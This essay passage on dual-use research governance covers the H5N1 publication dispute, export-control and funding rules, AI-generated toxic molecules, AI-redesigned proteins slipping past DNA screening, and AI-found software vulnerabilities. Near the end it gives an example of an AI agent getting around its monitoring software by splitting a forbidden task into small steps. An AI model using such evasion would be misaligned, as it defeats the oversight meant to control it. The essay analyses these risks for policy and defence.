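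The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012, with revised papers, new data from the authors and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. It also advised him not to add information that would help someone build a highly lethal virus that could spread through the air between mammals.

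*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about nine months after the Malta conference. *Science* also printed a companion study of how likely such a virus was to arise naturally.

It is hard to say what changed the board's mind. The majority said the revised papers made clear that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus both highly lethal and airborne, and that new field evidence had made the findings more valuable for public health. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka likewise credited a better understanding of the public-health implications. But in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, Christos Charatsis, a researcher on export controls, found few signs of major revision. He inferred from the context that the revisions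 mostly removed some terminology and stressed the value of the research.

The board also had fewer options by March. In December it could recommend publishing the papers in part, but participants at the WHO meeting had since concluded that partial publication would not work.

### Why redaction failed

When a paper is redacted, people with a good reason to see the removed details need the full version, but nobody had a way to distribute it to them.

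Someone would have had to decide who could receive the restricted details. A health ministry tracking bird flu on its country's farms has a strong claim, and so does a vaccine laboratory. But a ministry may have hundreds of employees, and governments disagree about whose scientists to trust. According to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), the experts in Geneva discussed a mechanism for giving the details to legitimate recipients, but decided that nobody could quickly build one that fitted the complicated mix of national and international laws.

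American freedom-of-information law also made it harder to share the full papers only with approved scientists. Anyone may ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency can refuse only on certain grounds, such as classification or the protection of trade secrets. An unclassified paper about flu does not obviously fit any of them, so if NIH had kept and distributed the full papers, it might have had to send them to anyone who asked. A private organisation could have held the papers without being subject to this law, but none had the job of vetting foreign scientists.

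Export law could also have blocked the plan. US rules exempt fundamental research from licensing, and as Charatsis explains, the exemption depends on whether scientists ordinarily publish the results and share them broadly. Research can lose the exemption if the scientists agree that the government may refuse permission to publish. The rules therefore make it easier to publish results to everyone than to share them with a few people. *Science* could print controlled technical details without a licence. But if its editors cut those details, Fouchier's American colleagues might have needed a licence to email them to a health official in Vietnam.

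The board had also hoped to separate the warning from the instructions, but the two overlapped. Health officials wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses, and the same information would have helped someone trying to make a dangerous virus. Deleting the details would have made the paper less useful to both.

The board's majority and minority still agreed that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need for them, because more such findings would soon appear. No such system existed in 2012, so the board had to choose between publishing both papers in full and publishing neither. Managed access of this kind, with a standing procedure for vetting applicants, came years later for some AI-designed proteins.

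### The arguments for and against publication

The twelve members who voted to publish Fouchier's paper thought that nobody could use it to cause harm in the near term. They also expected it to help officials watch for dangerous strains, judge the risk from viruses already circulating, and decide which vaccines to stockpile. Governments that share flu samples expect to hear what scientists learn from them, and the members worried that withholding the results could lead some to stop cooperating.

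The six dissenters thought that the paper would enable misuse directly and soon. Fouchier's altered virus seemed to them as harmful as the strain he started with, whereas Kawaoka had used less virulent strains. They also expected the benefits to arrive slowly, if at all. Viruses in nature may not evolve as they do in a laboratory, so health officials who searched for Fouchier's mutations might overlook more important ones. The world's surveillance systems were also too weak to spot a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

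Fauci made the best-known argument for doing such experiments. *The Fauci factor* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) quotes a November 2012 article in which he said that a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature, and that the need to stay ahead of it was a main reason to accept some risk. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, replies that nobody had measured the risks against the benefits before the work began. Other critics pointed out that the virus behind the devastating 1918 pandemic had a lower fatality rate than H5N1.

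Both sides agreed that a pandemic would be terrible, so they were arguing about probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H5N1 has a 1% chance each year of starting a human pandemic naturally, and that publishing the papers would help health officials prevent one in every hundred such pandemics. Publication would then lower the yearly risk of a natural pandemic by one in ten thousand. If a deliberate or accidental pandemic would be equally bad, publication is worthwhile only if it raises the yearly risk of one by less than that. The twelve members could believe the increase was much smaller and the six that it was much larger, and no data could settle the matter. The Congressional Research Service notes that there is no generally accepted way to calculate these probabilities.

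Later events have not settled it either. Wain-Hobson says virologists have still never predicted a pandemic, since the next one came from a coronavirus. That is evidence against the claim that such experiments show which virus is coming, but only weak evidence about whether they improved preparations for flu. Nobody has publicly traced an attack or outbreak to the two papers, but this is equally weak evidence for the other side, because such attacks are rare and 14 years is a short time.

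Terrorism and laboratory accidents also call for different remedies. An accident can happen whether or not the scientists publish, and hiding the methods can reduce that risk only by discouraging other laboratories from repeating the work. By the time the board saw the papers, the altered viruses were already in freezers in Rotterdam and Madison. Over the next few years, public debate shifted from terrorism towards accidents, which made it seem better to intervene while experiments were still being planned.

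### The Dutch export licence

The American debate surprised the Dutch government. Many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper, but no law let them do so directly. According to slides from a 2015 meeting in Geneva, hosted by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), the government saw an export licence as its only instrument.

European Union rules require a licence to send listed goods and technology outside the EU. The list includes dangerous strains of avian influenza and the technical information needed to develop or produce them. Because *Science* has its offices in the United States, Dutch officials treated sending the manuscript there as an export. Fouchier faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 if he sent it without a licence.

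Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. According to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, he said he would never seek a permit to publish a scientific paper, because he did not want to create a precedent. On 23 April 2012 three Dutch ministers held an international expert meeting on the risks and benefits of publication. Fouchier applied under protest the next day, and the government granted the licence without conditions on 27 April.

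Erasmus objected formally, lost, and sued. In September 2013 the District Court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It accepted that licensing would delay some papers and could restrict access to sensitive findings, but it held that preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction mattered more. Fouchier's side also argued that Dutch scientists would be at a disadvantage because no other EU country would have required a licence, but the court called this hypothetical.

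In July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling without deciding who was right. It reasoned that Fouchier had received the licence he asked for, so winning could not have improved his position and the lower court should not have heard the case. The dispute ended much as the *Progressive* case had, with the paper in print and the legal question open. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had advised the Dutch science academy on biosecurity, told Arms Control Law that Dutch researchers generally assumed they still needed a licence. To get a ruling, a scientist would have to go to court before applying for a licence or after being refused one, and wait years to publish.

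The licence rule also fits journals badly. Export law assumes that an exporter sends something to a known recipient, but anyone can read a published paper. Charatsis asks whether the exporter is the author or the editor, and whether each foreign reviewer needs a separate licence. Van der Bruggen said that an author would formally need no licence to publish in a Dutch journal, though people around the world could read the article within minutes. Conference talks raise the same problem, and Fouchier had already presented his first results in Malta.

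The workload could also become large. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year on listed pathogens. Van der Bruggen and his colleagues had proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult at any point in a project. The government rejected the proposal in October 2014, saying that its export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

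### How the court read the basic-research exemption

The EU rules exempt "basic scientific research" and information already in the public domain. Fouchier claimed both exemptions, and the Haarlem court's interpretation of them matters well beyond virology.

The EU defines basic scientific research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Fouchier said he wanted to understand the genetic principles behind airborne transmission. The Dutch government replied that the individual experiments had practical objectives even if the project as a whole did not. The court agreed, saying that exemptions from a law against weapons proliferation must be read narrowly and that showing how to make a flu strain transmissible between mammals was a practical goal.

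Almost any experiment could fail this test, because each laboratory step is meant to produce some result. Scientists also have reason to describe their work as practical, since funders value applications such as vaccines. Fouchier had described the project both as basic research and as useful for surveillance and drug development. The public-health benefits that supported publication thus weakened his claim to the exemption.

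His public-domain argument resembled the one that Morland's lawyers made in 1979. He said that other scientists had already published the methods and that he had only applied them systematically. The Haarlem court accepted that the methods were known but held that his team's steps and choices had led to entirely new results. In Morland's case, Judge Warren had relied instead on concepts that he could not find in public sources.

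The same paper was exempt under the American rule, because the US definition of fundamental research includes applied work and depends on whether the scientists are free to publish. Charatsis finds this logic peculiar, because a company may keep a harmless formula secret to protect its profits, while a university may freely publish a dangerous discovery.

| | Haarlem court's reading of EU rules | US rule |
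|---|---|---|
| Main test | Does the work have a practical aim? | Are the scientists free to publish, and do they ordinarily do so? |
| Applied research | Not exempt | Exempt if openly shared |
| New result from published methods | Needs a licence if the technology is on the list | Exempt if openly shared |
| Fouchier's paper | Needed a licence | Needed none |

A question about how to build a better AI agent has an obvious practical aim, so a predictor's answer would hardly ever count as basic research in the Haarlem court's sense. In the United States, the exemption would not cover a company that sold the answers privately, but it would probably cover one that posted them all online. Both countries would require a licence only if the government had already put that kind of technology on its control list.

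### From finished papers to planned experiments

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council listed seven kinds of dangerous experiment that it said should be reviewed in advance, including work that makes a pathogen more transmissible or changes which species it infects. Both H5N1 projects fitted that description. The committee also proposed the advisory board that reviewed the two papers seven years later.

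Fouchier's project had passed many checks before it began. NIH had approved the money, and his laboratory had upgraded its containment for the work. He had also served on an advisory group for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Van der Bruggen knew of no rule that he had broken. But the checks mostly concerned whether the virus could escape from the building, and nobody had asked what would happen when the results became public.

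The US government tried to close this gap with *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern*, issued on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review. It required federal agencies to search the projects they funded for work that involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and was expected to have any of seven listed effects. If an agency found such work, it had to agree with the scientists on a plan to reduce the risk. A second policy in 2014 required universities and other funded institutions to do a similar review.

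The list made the policy easy to apply, because a scientist could check in a minute whether her microbe was on it. But the policy didn't cover other pathogens, including all coronaviruses, even if an experiment made them far more dangerous.

In October 2014 the government went further and stopped new funding for selected gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It also asked scientists with other funding to pause voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017. Following White House guidance from earlier that year, the Department of Health and Human Services then began reviewing any project likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen before deciding whether to fund it.

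The Biden administration combined these rules into one broader policy in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

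That deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement policy. Later that month, Reason (2025) reported that NIH still seemed to be funding some risky work on viruses. For more than a year, scientists were under an order to stop dangerous research without a finished rule explaining which research it covered.

### American policy in late 2026

The White House science office approved the replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July. The policy bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, or bringing back an extinct one. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", a phrase that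 covers damage to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment.

The ban is not limited to a list of pathogens. Cobb's summary for American scientific societies, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), describes this as a move from a limited list to a judgement about consequences. The new test can cover a microbe that nobody has made yet, but careful reviewers may disagree about whether it covers a particular experiment. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) therefore urges agencies to adopt objective criteria that both experts and AI systems could apply.

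A second category, "potential" dangerous research, can still receive money after a review. The process for a virologist who wants a federal grant has several steps:

- She states in writing whether her project meets either definition, and her university certifies the answer.
- If the project might qualify, she and a university committee of at least five experts weigh its risks and benefits before she applies.
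- If an agency wants to fund it, they write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it cannot become dangerous.
- A single national review body then advises the agency, normally within 90 days and within 30 in urgent cases.
- Once the work begins, the committee checks it every year. If a result may cross the line, she must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose leaders answered "no". Scientists or universities that break the rules can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

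Much of this system does not exist yet. The deadlines count from 20 July. The government has until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance for institutions, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to form their committees. As of early October 2026, the 2025 order still suspends potentially dangerous projects, and the suspension lasts until agencies finish this work.

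Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and reads it as a ban on experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. His reading is probably right, since both projects set out to make a flu virus more transmissible and the second condition requires only that serious consequences "could" follow. The virologist Ian Lipkin and the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff objected to the policy in the *Baltimore Sun* in August. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *Headwinds and harm*, quotes their claim that knowing how genetic changes make microbes more or less virulent is essential to detecting, preventing and treating pandemic diseases. He answers that the ban covers only experiments that make microbes more dangerous, and asks for one example of a drug, test or vaccine that came from such experiments.

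| Fact | US advisory board, 2011–12 | Dutch export licence, 2012 | US policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The government refers a finished paper | Controlled flu technology is about to leave the EU | A planned or current experiment could have one of seven outcomes |
| Decision | The board advises; authors and journals decide | The Dutch government, before the paper leaves | The scientist and university first, then the funding agency with outside advice |
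| Reach | Nobody | Anyone exporting from the Netherlands | Scientists and institutions that receive federal life-science money |
| Forbidden act | None | Sending the paper abroad without a licence | Using federal money for the experiment |
| End | The authors publish | The government grants the licence | No end date; a review at least every four years |
| Capacity | Two papers in about half a year | One paper in three days; perhaps 100 a year if officials checked them all | Unknown, with up to 90 days for each full review |

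### What the funding rules leave out

Deciding whether to fund an experiment before it is done avoids several of the problems of 2012. The government does not have to recall a result that reviewers, editors and conference audiences have already seen. Refusing to fund an experiment also raises far fewer constitutional problems than forbidding publication.

The new policy still includes some control over information. An experiment can count as dangerous partly because of an "information hazard", meaning harm that could come from the knowledge it produces. To get a grant, a scientist may have to agree to a plan that limits how she shares data or requires her to warn journals before she submits a paper. If these terms let the government block publication, the project could lose its status as fundamental research under export law. The policy gives journals no new duty. It suggests that editors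 "could consider" stricter review of sensitive manuscripts, so their position is about the same as in 2011.

Privately funded research is the larger gap. Institutions that take no federal funds need not comply, although the government warns in the policy that ignoring its advice may hurt their chances of getting future federal funding. Universities that do take federal funds must report risky projects that other sources pay for. The government says Congress would have to pass a law to stop all such research. An interagency group is to consider options.

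The policy also does not cover work done entirely on a computer, such as using software to design new forms of biological agents, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list. The rules apply once a grant proposal includes a plan to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government will monitor the use of AI in biology without banning it, even for hazardous projects.

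Both gaps would matter for design insights about AI agents. Companies such as Anthropic pay for a large share of AI research themselves, so a condition on federal grants would not reach them. Once a computer has designed an agent, the only step left is to run it, which needs no laboratory or delivery of biological material. Anthropic's automated researchers wrote up each test beforehand, which gave reviewers something like a grant proposal to read. But a test took only about half an hour, and the national biology reviewers may take 90 days. A predictor that estimates test results could make the problem harder, because a customer could learn much of the result before anyone had proposed an experiment.

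## Dangerous results already generated by machines: molecules, proteins and software flaws

Software has already produced large amounts of dangerous knowledge. In 2021 a drug company's program listed thousands of possible nerve agents. A Microsoft team later used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that safety checks missed many of them. In 2026 Anthropic's models found tens of thousands of possible weaknesses in widely used software. In each case, the people who ran the software decided what to do with the results, mostly without any law to guide them.

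### Forty thousand molecules in under six hours

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for drugs for rare diseases. In 2020, Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to give a conference talk on how someone might misuse AI drug discovery. The company's scientists later admitted that they had never thought about it.

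Fabio Urbina, a scientist at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, and Sean Ekins, its chief executive, used a program that invents molecules and scores them with models that predict each molecule's effects. The program normally penalizes predicted toxicity, but they reversed this to search for toxic molecules. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, although the training data contained none of them. Many of the other molecules were new, and the models predicted that some would be more toxic than any publicly known chemical warfare agent.

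Nobody made or tested any of these molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI drug design, therefore concludes that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-discovery program and how much such a search turns up, but did not show that these particular molecules are toxic.

Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and decided not to narrow the list further. They and two co-authors described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They published the general idea, the number of molecules, the running time and a chart comparing predicted toxicity with that of VX. They withheld the details of their method, though the journal's reviewers could see them.

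According to Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the manuscript before the authors submitted it. The authors had already censored themselves, but the editor and reviewers cut more details. Publication took five months, and the journal accidentally released the article before telling the authors. The company had used US government research grants to develop its software, but the US policy on dual-use research did not cover computer searches for chemicals.

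After the article appeared, Ekins and his colleagues briefed the White House science office and spoke to arms control bodies, and the FBI called. In his slides, Ekins still asks whether the article should have been published at all.

Withholding the details probably gave limited protection. The article said that the company's program resembled publicly available open-source software, and that the molecules could be erased but the knowledge of how to recreate them could not. A competent chemist who reads that the reversal worked already has the main idea, much as Clifford Cocks had a head start because he knew that a solution existed.

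*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* divides potential misusers into ordinary people, committed small groups with some money and skill, and states. Its example of a small group is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Withholding details would matter mainly for small groups, because states may be able to rebuild missing data and models for themselves, and an ordinary person could do little with a list of molecules.

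Some experts doubted that the exercise showed much of a threat. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable, since the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American (*AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*) that past programmes had repeatedly failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that producing so many candidates so easily could still speed up weapons development.

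Urbina and his co-authors proposed that companies check users' credentials before giving them sensitive models, and offer the models through an interface that limits how many molecules each person can request. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought such regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology readily leads to weapons. A limit on requests would make it harder to produce results in bulk, but would do less to stop a user who needs only a few good answers, like the gardener who found her best design with ten questions.

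### Redesigned proteins and DNA orders

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Different chains can fold into similar shapes, so AI tools can rewrite much of a protein's sequence while trying to keep its function. Biologists use these tools to make better enzymes and medicines.

To make a designed protein, a laboratory usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Many of these companies screen orders for sequences that resemble known toxins or parts of dangerous viruses. A toxin rewritten by AI might differ enough from the original that the screening software would not flag it.

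Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, tested whether DNA companies' screening would catch AI-generated versions of the toxin ricin before a workshop on AI safety in October 2023. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that he worked with Bruce Wittmann, also of Microsoft, and David Baker, a biochemist who later won a Nobel Prize. They sent the sequences to four companies, and virtually all the sequences passed. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised them that they probably did not want to distribute their paper.

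According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and DNA screening programs did not catch them consistently. The team spent about two years working on a fix with DNA companies and the makers of screening software before publishing the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science* on 2 October 2025. Once developers had updated them, the programs flagged on average about 97% of the variants that the team judged most likely to still work.

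The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. Other software estimated which variants would work, so the 97% figure measures detection of plausible designs, not proven toxins. The remaining 3% is also less of a risk than it may seem. If someone ordered a hundred variants hoping that three would pass, the other 97 would raise an alarm, provided that one company received all the orders or the companies shared information about them.

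DNA synthesis companies can stop dangerous designs because a design on a screen must still be made into a physical substance. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues call DNA synthesis a key choke point for this reason in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. But a laboratory that owns a synthesis machine does not need to order from anyone. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans, who co-wrote the study, pointed to a 2023 executive order that encouraged makers of these machines to screen their customers. President Trump had revoked that order in January 2025.

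### Managed access to the protein data

Developers of screening software need the study's variants to test their products, but the full data would also show an attacker which variants got past the software. American biosecurity advisers had faced a similar choice over the H5N1 papers and had no way to send the withheld parts to the right people.

This time the researchers set up the means before they published. They gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, and *Science* agreed to publish the paper on that basis. The arrangement works as follows:

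- The researchers sorted the data and code into tiers by how much harm each part could do, from summaries to working software.
- A scientist who wants restricted material applies to IBBIS and explains who she is, where she works and what she needs the material for.
- A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
- If the committee approves, she signs an agreement that limits how she may use the material and forbids her to pass it on.
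- IBBIS can release material openly once the danger has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

The researchers also gave IBBIS money to keep the system running. IBBIS is a private body, so it is not subject to the American freedom-of-information law, which had been an obstacle in 2012. But its agreements bind only the people who sign them. The design tools in the study were open-source, so a skilled person could generate new variants without applying for access. Managed access mainly protects the knowledge of which variants escaped which program, and this knowledge becomes less useful as companies install the updates.

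Committee review is also slow. A committee can study an application for a fixed set of files. If a predictor produced hundreds of sensitive answers a day, the committee could vet the customers but could not examine each answer. Vetting would not stop an approved customer from misusing the answers, though it would leave a record of who received what.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

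A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's makers did not intend, such as read private files. An exploit is a technique or piece of code that takes advantage of the mistake. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown vulnerabilities and write exploits for them on its own.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among them. Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that other companies would soon have equally capable ones. It wanted defenders to find and fix the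 flaws in their software first.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in a 22 May update that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

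At first, the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let them share findings and tools with regulators, open-source developers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure practice (Quartz, 2026). The original rule may have limited leaks, but it would also have kept findings from outsiders who used the same code.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Companies everywhere build products on this public code, which volunteers often maintain. By May the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Independent security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be high or critical.

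One of the real flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The developers fixed it before Anthropic published the technical details.

The limited release did not last long. In June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards. The US government then restricted both that model and Mythos 5 with an export order.

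### How timed disclosure works

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a vulnerability tells the software's maintainers privately and sets a date on which the details will become public. This is a compromise between publishing at once, which helps attackers, and telling nobody, which leaves users exposed if someone else finds the vulnerability. The deadline gives the maintainers time to write a patch (a corrected version of the code) and a reason not to delay.

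Maintainers usually have 90 days to release a patch before researchers publish the details of a flaw. If they release one sooner, researchers generally wait about another 45 days, because users need time to install it. A patch can reveal the flaw, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

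Anthropic plans to shorten its 90-day deadline for publishing vulnerabilities that Claude discovers, starting with reports from 1 January 2027. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it will aim to publish serious vulnerabilities after 30 days and others after 45, or when a patch comes out if that is earlier. Maintainers who are making progress can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using the vulnerability, the target drops to 7 days. Full technical details will generally follow 30 days after a patch.

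Attackers may find the same vulnerability independently, which is a reason for shorter disclosure deadlines. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 1% chance of finding a given vulnerability each day. The chance that they find it within 30 days is about 26%, and within 90 days about 60%. As models like Mythos become more common, the daily chance rises, and keeping a vulnerability secret for a long time protects users less.

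For each vulnerability it finds, Anthropic also publishes a dated hash, or fingerprint, of the details. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the vulnerability, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. This public ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. A company running a predictor could keep a similar record of withheld answers, which would let outsiders see later what it had known and when.

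### How many vulnerabilities people have fixed

Anthropic's models have found vulnerabilities much faster than people can deal with them. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains gives the following totals for 2 November, covering Mythos Preview and its other Claude models:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
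| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported, and 1.7% of everything the models flagged. Most of the reports (3,225) went to maintainers without outside review, so some are probably false alarms, which would make the share of real vulnerabilities fixed a little higher than 12%.

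In June, the Atlantic Council found 97 patches for 1,596 reports on the same dashboard, or 6%. The share has since risen, even as the number of reports has tripled. Maintainers have also had little time to patch the recently reported flaws. But Anthropic blames the low totals partly on an overloaded system. In May it said a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said security reports to his project had doubled in a year.

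An outside count is lower still. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counts the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. He found 202 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) and 217 by November (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The ledger may lag behind the dashboard, since Anthropic did not update it from May until early September. The dashboard's 629 is Anthropic's own figure, and maintainers sometimes fix a vulnerability without announcing it, so neither number is exact.

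Companies that own their code can fix flaws much faster. In the first three weeks of a product called Claude Security, customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They could change their own programs at once, whereas an open-source volunteer has to read a stranger's report and make sure the fix doesn't break anything for other users.

The backlog is also a security risk. In November, roughly 28,000 possible vulnerabilities on Anthropic's list had been neither reviewed by outsiders nor reported to maintainers. Anyone who stole that list would have many leads, a lot of them probably real.

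### The government clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the defence and homeland security departments, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop organisations from scanning the same code twice, confirm that reported vulnerabilities are real, and decide which patches matter most. The order also rules out using its section on advanced models to require a licence for developing or releasing them.

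The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. A senior official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would sort and fix the vulnerabilities (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The White House did not name the participating companies. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Gold Eagle could not order anyone to fix anything. The government had also not explained who would run it day to day or how it would protect the sensitive reports. The second omission is serious because a central store of unpatched vulnerabilities would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

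In August the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Treasury launched the first working part, software that takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) explains that acceptable reports then go into the agency's existing disclosure system. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. Removing duplicates saves time for the people who check reports but does not give volunteers more time to write patches.

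The six facts look like this for the three kinds of machine-generated result:

| Fact | Molecules, 2021–22 | Protein data, 2025 | Software vulnerabilities, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The authors' own unease | The authors judge that the data could help someone evade screening | A model flags a possible vulnerability |
| Decision | The authors, a Swiss government laboratory, then the journal | The authors and journal set the terms; a committee rules on each request | Anthropic, usually with outside firms or maintainers |
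| Reach | The people who had the details | People who sign an agreement | Anthropic and its partners |
| Forbidden act | None in law; the authors chose not to publish the method | Passing on the material | Publishing details early, under Anthropic's own policy |
| End | No date | Release once the danger has fallen | A patch or a deadline |
| Capacity | One paper in five months | One collection of data, one applicant at a time | 5,087 reports in about a year |

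### Does a design insight have a repair?

Timed disclosure works because a software flaw is of little use to attackers once users have installed a patch. The flaw needs to stay secret only as long as the repair takes, and a particular group of people can make the repair and usually wants to.

Some of a predictor's answers about AI agents would fit this pattern. For example, the predictor might explain that a certain agent can get around its monitoring software by splitting a forbidden task into small steps. That is a weakness in a particular product, which the company that makes the monitor can correct, and a deadline would give the company a reason to hurry. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers worked on roughly this kind of problem when they looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of models.

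An insight that makes agents better at planning cannot be patched like a software flaw, because it contains no mistake to correct and helps anyone who builds agents. Delaying its publication by 90 days would help only if someone used the time to prepare. Private disclosure would also have a different effect, since a software company that learns about a vulnerability in its product has every reason to remove it, whereas an AI company that learns about a better design has every reason to use it.

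The nearest substitute for a repair would be to strengthen whatever the more capable agent might attack. Project Glasswing did something like this for a whole model. Anthropic could not make Mythos Preview's abilities harmless, so it gave defenders early access and time to fix their own systems. Advance warning of a design insight could let companies improve the isolation of their agents or patch the software those agents might break into. It is hard to say how long they would need. Glasswing's defenders had specific lists of flaws to fix, and most of the reported ones were still unpatched after seven months.

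The protein study suggests another substitute for a repair. Instead of repairing the toxins, developers updated the programs that screen DNA orders. For agents, companies that rent out computing power might similarly watch for customers using a dangerous method. But someone would first have to tell those companies what the method is, which would spread the secret to more people. The companies might also be unable to see the method in use, because a customer who rents a server can keep its code and data private, while a DNA order contains the sequence to be checked.

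## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

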